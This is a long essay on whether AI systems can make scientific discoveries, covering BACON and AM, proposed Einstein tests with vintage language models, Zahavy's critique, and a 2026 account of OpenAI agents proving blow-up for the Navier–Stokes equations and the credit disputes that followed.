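| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*BACON's rules worked through with modern planetary figures.*

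A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. These three steps produce Kepler's third law, which Kepler found in 1618, more than twenty years after he first wrote about how the planets' periods depend on their distances.

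Langley and his co-authors also used a seventeenth-century astronomer's less tidy figures for the moons of Jupiter, for which D³/P² (distance cubed over period squared) varies between about 51 and 58. BACON finds a law there only if someone sets it to ignore deviations of about 7%.

Later versions of BACON rediscovered Ohm's law and the law relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. They could also invent a property, such as the specific heat of a liquid, when a substance kept behaving the same way. So the programmers could repeat their success almost at will, on laws they already knew. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, thinks BACON mattered because it explained part of the discovery process as explicit steps, not because of the laws it found.

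The obvious objection is that people had done most of the work before the program started. They chose the two columns that matter, left out the planets' brightness and color, and knew that a simple formula connected the two. Even the distances in the first column depended on a scientific revolution, because astronomers needed Copernicus's system to calculate the planets' relative distances from observations, which the old Earth-centered astronomy didn't allow.

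Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes what happens when the data leave out the variable that matters. In the 1840s the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, which fitted his belief that bad air collected in low places. In fact, low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated river. A program might have found a better formula for Farr's figures, but it would not have found the microbe, because his data had no column for it.

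The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi raised a similar objection in 1988, arguing that creative people find problems while BACON only solved them. Simon replied that finding a problem is a kind of problem solving, which other programs could take on. He could also point out that scientists divide their work in the same way. Kepler, for example, relied on Tycho Brahe's observations.

Simon backed up the thesis with an experiment. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), he and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers were, and four of them found Kepler's law. This is good evidence that the last step, finding a law that fits the data, takes no special gift. But if people can do it in a laboratory session, Kepler's two decades must have gone into something else, such as deciding that distances and periods should obey a common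 law.

Simon's reply was partly a promise about future programs, and researchers have kept some of it. In 1988 Simon and Deepak Kulkarni published a program that chose its next experiment and followed up surprising results. King's group later built a robot called Adam that chose and carried out real experiments on yeast genes. But people still decided that yeast genes were worth studying, and King says that humans remain better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

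Programs that find equations have also improved. According to Djajadikerta, one called AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for earlier software. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) cites a candidate formula for the concentration of dark matter that came from this method, so Djajadikerta goes too far when he says that such programs haven't shown they can find new equations. The paper sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It gives AI examples of the first two, but only a question mark for new frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity.

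They also think that the most prominent AI work has moved from finding laws to pure prediction. Djajadikerta describes researchers who trained a neural network on ten million simulated solar systems. The network predicted orbits accurately but had learned a patchwork of regularities instead of gravity. A modern network can therefore outperform BACON at prediction and still miss the law that BACON finds in three steps.

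### Lenat's Automated Mathematician

In the mid-1970s, at Stanford, Douglas Lenat tried to automate the step that BACON left to people. He wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, to invent its own concepts and decide which ones to pursue. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. The rules created new concepts by altering old ones and scored each for how interesting it seemed. AM then worked on whatever scored highest.

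One of AM's rules was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of divisors, it looked at numbers with very few of them, including those with exactly two, the primes. It then arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It also looked at numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat hadn't expected. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them.

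This looks like problem choice, and if AM had kept doing it, the program would have been far better evidence for Simon than BACON was. But AM produced little of interest after its early successes. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a computer language built around lists and inspired by mathematics, so a small random change to one of these programs often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics.

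Their best example is how AM reached the idea of number. Its program for testing whether two lists are equal compared the first items, then compared the rest of the lists in the same way. Without the comparison of first items, the program checks only whether the lists are equally long, and so whether they have the same number of items. AM did reach the concept this way, but it took only one deletion, and the design of Lisp had already supplied most of what was needed. When Lenat applied the same method to AM's rules of thumb, which were longer and less closely matched to the language, small changes mostly produced nonsense.

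Lenat also judged his program's success by recognizing concepts he knew from school. A program that produces many concepts will produce some familiar ones, and the person reading the output may supply much of their meaning. Language models raise the same problem, because a sympathetic reader can easily fill in what their fluent sentences leave out.

### The Einstein test

In May 2026 the computer scientist David Harel and four co-authors proposed a stricter procedure called the Einstein test. A panel of experts secretly chooses a historic breakthrough and assembles everything people knew beforehand, and the machine may learn only from that material. The panel tells it which problems troubled scientists at the time. The machine can also request experiments that were possible then, and the panel supplies the results. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery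 or better.

The experiments improve on BACON because the machine has to decide what data it needs. The panel still chooses the problem, though, and it is very hard to state a problem without hinting at the solution. Harel and his co-authors warn against such hints, yet they suggest that a machine set to discover special relativity might have to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. In 1905 no one had observed time dilation, which was a prediction of the theory the machine is supposed to find.

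Formal equivalence is also a poor standard for this case, because the machine could pass by copying Lorentz's 1904 equations from its training text without producing Einstein's new idea of time.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for predicting protein structures, proposed a simpler version in February 2026. Developers would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This avoids the problem with Lorentz, because nobody had the equations of general relativity in 1911.

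But a 1911 cutoff is generous. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with Hassabis's cutoff could have read both papers. It would start roughly where Hilbert did in the summer of 1915, knowing Einstein's question but without Einstein's later work on the geometry. A cutoff before 1907 would make the test far harder.

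### Models trained only on old books

Several groups have since trained "vintage language models", which learn only from text written before a given date. In a 2026 project called *Machina Mirabilis*, Michael Hla used one to attempt a version of the test. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of the observations from landmark experiments to see whether it could arrive at quantum theory or relativity.

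The model had two near misses. In one answer it stated that light is made up of definite quantities of energy, an idea Einstein published in 1905. In another it suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, which he published in 1907. But it did not develop either idea into a theory that could make predictions. Hla concluded that the model was too small to reason properly, though he saw glimpses of intuition.

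That verdict seems fair, perhaps a little kind. Newton thought light consisted of particles, so old books contain many sentences close to the first answer. Einstein's achievement was to work out what such quantities implied, including how the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal depends on the color of the light. Hla could hardly avoid supplying observations, since some crucial measurements were made after 1900. But anyone who selects the few experiments that later proved decisive has already chosen the problem. For example, a prompt about a closed box accelerating through empty space would contain most of Einstein's idea about gravity.

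How weak these models are becomes clear from easier tests. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained their own model, TypewriterLM, and gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
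| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

*Share of school science questions answered correctly, from Luo and colleagues. Guessing would score about 25%.*

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of the questions concern things that no one knew in 1900, which makes the test partly unfair. But a model this weak could not be expected to discover general relativity even if the method were perfect, so its failure is not evidence about what a stronger model would do.

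In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They repeat Hassabis's question but don't report trying to answer it. Talkie couldn't take that test anyway, because relativity was well known by 1930. It could be tested on later work, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation or Chester Carlson's patent for xerography. So far they have tried a more modest test, in which they showed Talkie some programs in Python, a modern computer language, and asked for new ones. It got some right, but only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

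Building a much better vintage model is hard because there isn't enough old text. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens, while modern models learn from trillions of words. The Royal Society's scientific papers make up 0.13% of their collection. The text of scanned books is also full of errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. They think they can collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far weaker than the systems of 2026.

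Talkie is badly informed even about its own period. It scored about 20 out of 100 on knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. The surviving record also has gaps. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, discussing another vintage model, notes that historical texts mostly represent the elite who wrote them. Language is a more serious gap for a test in physics. Einstein wrote in German, and much of the geometry he needed was in German, French or Italian, so a model trained mainly on English would miss many of the most important papers.

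The opposite danger is contamination, where a machine's training material contains the answer or traces of it. Talkie should have no information about events after 1930, yet it names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and also has facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A wrongly dated book or a modern editor's footnote can let such facts in. Training a model to hold a conversation can add more if a modern model is involved, as when Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge Talkie's answers. To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM only on answers made from the words of old documents, though they had Claude write some of the questions. For general relativity, one stray paragraph about curved space might give away the main idea.

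One way to use a strong modern model is to disguise the problem, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows why this is necessary and why it may fail. An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The five pairs included relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, plus two invented controls. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when it didn't, which is no better than chance. Even then, it got relativity right every time, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) is recognizable whatever the variables are called. The model also only had to choose between two finished explanations, which is much easier than inventing one.

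Researchers can also invent a world whose laws appear in no textbook, such as one where force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. In such trials, leading models often reverted to the real laws halfway through a calculation. This makes a failure hard to interpret, since it may come from the model's training on real physics.

Wolf's idea of testing current models on discoveries made after their training avoids most of these problems. It needs no old books and can use the strongest available model. But it leaves few discoveries to test on, since the importance of a recent one may not be clear yet.

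### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Hassabis's company, thinks a language model would fail any such test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to a friend, with experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Scientists can deduce predictions from the axioms and check them against experience, but they can't deduce the axioms from experience, so they have to jump to them.

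Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets streets and it rained, then the street is wet. Induction goes from many cases to a rule, such as inferring that rain wets streets after seeing wet streets follow every rainfall. Abduction proposes an explanation for a result, such as that the street is wet because it may have rained. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could come up with those assumptions itself.

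Zahavy rules out induction because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to learn from. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had tried to explain it with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. Neural networks learn by reducing their prediction errors, so Zahavy expects a machine would also have patched the old theory instead of replacing its concepts of space and time. He rules out deduction because it starts from axioms and so can't supply them.

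According to Zahavy, Einstein got his main axiom from an imagined bodily experience. In Newton's physics, a body's resistance to acceleration depends on its inertial mass, mᵢ, and the pull of gravity on its gravitational mass, m_g, so a falling body accelerates at

a = (m_g/mᵢ) × g,

where g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion, which is why all bodies fall alike. Newton's theory gives no reason for it. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that something pulls through empty space. If he lets go of a stone and a feather, the floor comes up to meet both at the same moment, and he can't tell this from standing on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are, locally, the same thing. Zahavy argues that a language model has never felt itself fall and has only words to work with, so it can't do this.

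Zahavy points out that in 1912 and 1913 Einstein and Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed the theory by two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such an error by dropping one assumption at a time. Some of the work we credit to Einstein's genius may therefore be the easiest part to automate.

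The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the rest is much weaker. It rests on how a model learns, which is different from what it can do afterwards. A network adjusts its parameters to reduce errors, but the finished model can still detect a contradiction between two theories that both fit their data. Zahavy himself accepts that it could detect one between Newton and Maxwell. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was also a remarkable fact in every physics textbook, and a search for simpler theories might well single it out. He answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that Einstein had to work through much messier equations to reach it. That is a good objection to a program that accepts only immediate improvements, but not every search program has that restriction.

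Part of Einstein's idea had already been put into words. In the *Principia* of 1687, Newton remarked that if equal accelerations act on a group of bodies in the same direction, the bodies move among themselves as though nothing were acting on them. This is close to Einstein's falling observer, and the training text of any model trained on old physics could include it. Einstein added that the same holds for light and everything else. Human physicists took 220 years to make that addition, so having a body was clearly not sufficient for making it.

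Discovering a physical law may not require a physical sensation. Feynman later derived general relativity by starting from the properties of a particle, not the sensation of falling, though he knew the result he was working towards. In his first paper on quantum mechanics, in 1925, Werner Heisenberg deliberately gave up trying to picture electrons in orbit. Zahavy also acknowledges that mathematicians make the same kind of jump within abstract formal systems. If they can do so without a physical sensation, it's unclear why a machine trained on mathematics couldn't.

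Zahavy's remedy is to give AI a "world model", a simulated environment in which it can act, for example by cutting an elevator's cable to see what happens. The stone and the feather will land together in any simulation that follows Newton, because the programmer built in the equality of the masses. The agent would still have to decide that this was worth explaining. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that models can already pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does. So the disagreement is about inventing an explanation that nobody has put into words. He did not test this with an experiment, and the vintage models are too weak to settle it.

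The best recent results in physics are consistent with Zahavy's view but do not prove it. One example is the gluon formula of early 2026, for which Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes who did what. The physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem that he could state clearly but that several attempts had failed to solve. GPT-5.2 proposed the answer, a stronger internal model proved it in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking it. Guessing a formula and proving it are the two kinds of reasoning that Zahavy accepts machines can do. Sky News Arabia reports that another OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and quotes the physicist Suvrat Raju's view that models still lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth asking.

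Zahavy ends by suggesting that inventors may need strong beliefs about how the world ought to be, which wouldn't require a body. Kepler was convinced that the Sun must be central. The Ruffian, a newsletter, adds that Michael Faraday expected the forces of nature to be connected because he thought one God had made them. Scientists can use such convictions to decide where to look when the data offer no guidance. The convictions are also often wrong. Kepler was just as sure that the planets' orbits fitted inside a nested set of regular solids. A company with a million copies of a model could give each a different conviction and accept that nearly all of them would fail, whereas no university could accept that failure rate among a million researchers.

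### Almost no human would pass

Elon Musk objected to Hassabis's test, according to the Greek site NewsNowGR. He argued that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so a machine that passed would be superintelligent, not just as intelligent as people in general. Musk is right about people in general. All the physicists of 1911 had the knowledge that the test allows, but only one of them produced the theory, so a machine as good as a typical professor would fail. But it is the right test for a company that promises a country of geniuses, because only a genius would pass it.

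The objection does show that a single attempt means little. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the theory each time it tried, it would need about 3,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But somebody would then have to find the right theory among 3,000 candidates. The judges of an Einstein test can do this easily because they already know the right theory. In 1915, Mercury's orbit would have ruled out many candidates, including Nordström's, but only for someone who no longer believed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing the orbit.

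Running the Einstein test with several training cutoffs would be more informative than a single pass or fail. A model that derives general relativity from everything published up to the summer of 1915 has done roughly what Hilbert almost did. With a 1911 cutoff, it would also have to find the mathematics itself, and with a cutoff before 1907, it would have to find the question too. No one could run a human control group, because every physicist alive has heard of general relativity.

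Harel and his co-authors also suggest a forward-looking test in which a machine with all of today's knowledge has to produce a new breakthrough. This rules out contamination, but judging the result takes time. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports an early case. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, worked out with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using about 400 million tokens. He claims that it gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones and that it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper a publicity stunt. Even if the theory survives, it would be hard to say whether Chandrasekaran or the model had the key insight, because he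 worked with it throughout.

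## Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

Physicists may need decades to judge a new theory of gravity, but a computer can check a mathematical proof within a day if someone writes it in a form the computer can read. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours. The agents were models that use tools and carry out many steps with little human input. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the others.

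### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

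The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed at some point within a finite time, which is called a singularity or "blow-up". A much simpler equation, dv/dt = v², shows how this can happen. The larger v gets, the faster it grows, so if v starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, the term (u·∇)u can make the velocity u amplify itself in a similar way, but viscosity counteracts this, and for about 90 years nobody could show whether viscosity always prevents a blow-up.

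Real water can't do this, because it is made of molecules. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that an answer would not radically change how anyone models the weather.

The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them settles it:

| Version | Space | Outside force | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
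| A | Infinite | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating, like a tiled pattern | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | The flow can break down |
| D | Repeating | Smooth | The flow can break down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports proofs of C and D. The fluid begins at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite even as the speed at its center grows without limit. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward while stretching "like spaghetti".

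This would be easy if any force were allowed. One could write down any flow that blows up, put it into the equation, and call whatever is left over f. In the simple equation with a force added, dv/dt = v² + f, the solution v = 1/(1 − t) requires no force. But v = 2/(1 − t) requires f = −2/(1 − t)², which itself becomes infinite, so the blow-up is built into the force. Versions C and D rule this out by requiring f to be smooth. The agents therefore had to find a flow in which the other terms become enormous but cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

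The September proof of version C settled the prize problem as the Clay Institute had worded it, but it did not disprove version A. Whether a fluid always stays smooth when no external force acts on it remained open. A stronger result on Navier–Stokes followed on November 20. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all six that were still open. They divided the model's agents into groups whose members could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions A and B of the problem and others received C and D, so the researchers didn't have to guess the answer in advance.

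The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a fluid without viscosity can blow up even when no outside force acts on it. This surprised the researchers, who decided Navier–Stokes was now their best prospect. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

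The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they had Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, collect the most useful insights from each group and put these into new prompts for other groups. The group that found the proof had received insights this way. Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, compared his team to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups.

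The agents finished on September 5. They had sent 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that this would cost $6 million to $10 million. The whole effort, including the problems the agents didn't solve, used about 300 billion tokens.

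GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean code compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but that is far less work than checking 166 pages.

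This is the closest anyone has come to testing Amodei's country of geniuses, and the organization seems to have mattered. Copies that choose their own tasks tend to duplicate one another, and OpenAI's staff countered this by assigning versions of the problem and carrying ideas between groups. But we can infer almost nothing from this result about λ, the exponent that sets how much extra researchers add, because OpenAI's account doesn't compare groups of different sizes on the same problem. A group of 1,000 agents might have found the proof just as quickly.

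The Navier–Stokes solution is also one success in six attempts. The agents didn't solve the other five Millennium problems, but those problems didn't get a full trial because the researchers took agents away from them. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven to be solved.

### How much of it was independent

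Ten years ago, almost nobody believed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations could blow up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* dates the change in opinion to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo showed that the Euler equations can blow up inside a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They simulated the flow on a computer and then accounted for every possible error. Most others in the field followed their example.

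Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different route, without computers, in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised in Madrid. He and Córdoba built an infinite series of flows, or layers, none of which blows up, and combined them in an "infinite cascade" that does. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. By 2023 they had proved blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. To win the prize, someone would have to make the force smooth and account for viscosity.

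Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic but collaborated in his spare time. They used language models from both companies. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year, until they proved that solutions of the Euler equations with a smooth force can blow up, on August 15. By August 22 they had checked the proof in Lean, and they planned to spend longer writing a readable version.

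The rumor that reached OpenAI was an exaggerated account of this result, since the pair hadn't solved any Millennium problem. On September 3, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to explain that the rumor was probably about him. OpenAI contacted him three days later, once its own proof was finished and checked. According to Buckmaster, the company offered to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result if he left Alpöge out. OpenAI says it offered to release the two results together and to recognize the pair's priority. Buckmaster declined and published three rough papers late on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

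Buckmaster told NPR that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more about his work than the company admitted. He and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models on the project, and very few other people were trying to show that the equations can break down under a smooth force. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody looked up user data. It also says it is unlikely, but possible, that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

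The similarity could have arisen without a leak. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the basic approach, the agents could read a copy of the internet, and two of the official versions of the problem allow a force. OpenAI's Euler result also differs from Buckmaster and Alpöge's. It needs no force, which makes it the harder theorem, since zero counts as a smooth force. Bubeck said the agents had proved it by completely different means. None of this rules out a leak, and only OpenAI has the records that could settle the matter.

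The timing was certainly not independent, because OpenAI started in response to the rumor. Knowing that others have solved a problem, or think they have, is a strong reason to spend millions of dollars on it. OpenAI says it turned to Navier–Stokes because of its own success with Euler. But it also says that by September 6 it believed from the rumor that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, so at some point the rumor must have been about that problem. Merton would have had trouble classifying the case. Hilbert got close to general relativity after Einstein had told him what to look for, and OpenAI's agents were at least sent to a problem that others had shown was within reach.

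Both teams also owed their main idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics. The two men had chosen an unfashionable method, the sort of choice Wolf thinks machines won't make. The agents then did what neither man had managed. Córdoba told Howlett that they were "a little bit in shock".

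The owners of AI models compete for priority, even though copies of the same model don't. Understanding AI points out that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear of a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish first. If everyone did this, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a related worry about whether researchers can still safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Mathematicians who decide they can't will work more slowly, which will offset some of what the agents add to mathematics.

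### What mathematicians learned from it

Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians had learned very little from the proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or explain how one idea leads to another. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written, but he was almost as harsh about his own rushed papers and described one of them as AI slop.

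Mathematicians had wanted more than a yes or no. Buckmaster said that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give them new tools for understanding complicated flows, such as turbulence. The proof may contain such tools, since the agents got rid of the rough force somewhere in its 166 pages. The Lean check can't show whether they did this with a new technique that is useful elsewhere or only carried out a very long calculation using Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade. A new technique would be a breakthrough in method, though even the long calculation would be an extraordinary answer to an old question.

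Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Maynard, Hairer and Tao, published a joint letter on September 11 calling the goals of AI companies and mathematicians "severely misaligned", according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They argue that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that a famous problem is useful mainly because working on it tends to produce new methods, which other mathematicians then simplify and teach to students. El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos* reports that the medallists also warned that mass-producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground instead of bringing new ideas to life. They added that companies announce solutions too hastily to credit earlier work properly.

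Tao compares solving a problem to lifting weights at a gym, where nobody benefits if a machine does the lifting. The comparison fits students better than it fits the finished proof, which other people can study. The concern in the letter about fertile ground is harder to answer, because a solved problem attracts fewer people. If the machine's proof stays unreadable, mathematicians may lose both the problem and the methods they would have invented while trying to solve it.

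OpenAI responded on September 21 by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians, which Hairer joined, to help it review and explain new results. The group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

### From one Erdős problem to 722 papers

Similar results came both before and after Navier–Stokes. Earlier, in May 2026, another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the disproof among the year's most remarkable results.

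A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives most points four such neighbors. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, two points are one unit apart when they are separated by five steps in one direction, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far enough from the edge then has 12 neighbors, which gives about 6n pairs in a large grid. Still finer grids give more, but the number of neighbors grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a fixed power of n, so their advantage grows with n.

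Erdős had chosen the problem and offered money for a solution, but most experts believed the opposite of what the model proved. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the proof had already inspired further work by August. So people can learn from a machine's proof, at least when someone explains it to them.

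The *Ten advances* were results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra produced on ten more open problems. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000, which the programmer Simon Willison takes to mean $2,000 for each problem. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Some mathematicians also accused OpenAI of research misconduct. The company replied, in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

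On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, so there are about half as many separate achievements as manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. If each group corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the attempts led to a publishable result. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important question about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a tiny fraction of what Navier–Stokes took.

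OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

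Only three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, but no one has read the rest carefully. By late November, according to Infobae, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the others to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him, while Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favorite problems. Michael Douglas of Harvard was much more enthusiastic and thought the release began a new era, surpassing even Navier–Stokes.

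Reading the manuscripts is now the slow step. If an expert needed two weeks to understand each one, all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Lean can be used to find errors, but not to determine which manuscripts are worth two weeks of an expert's time.

The release shows that OpenAI can repeat its success on a large scale, at least with questions precise enough for a proof to settle them. Bell Labs never came close to this rate. But the release counts answers and, like Lotka's counts, doesn't measure their importance. A model that solves 9% of 4,000 problems may have had hundreds of good ideas. Or it may have applied known methods to hundreds of problems that no specialist had found time for, which would be very useful but require much less insight.

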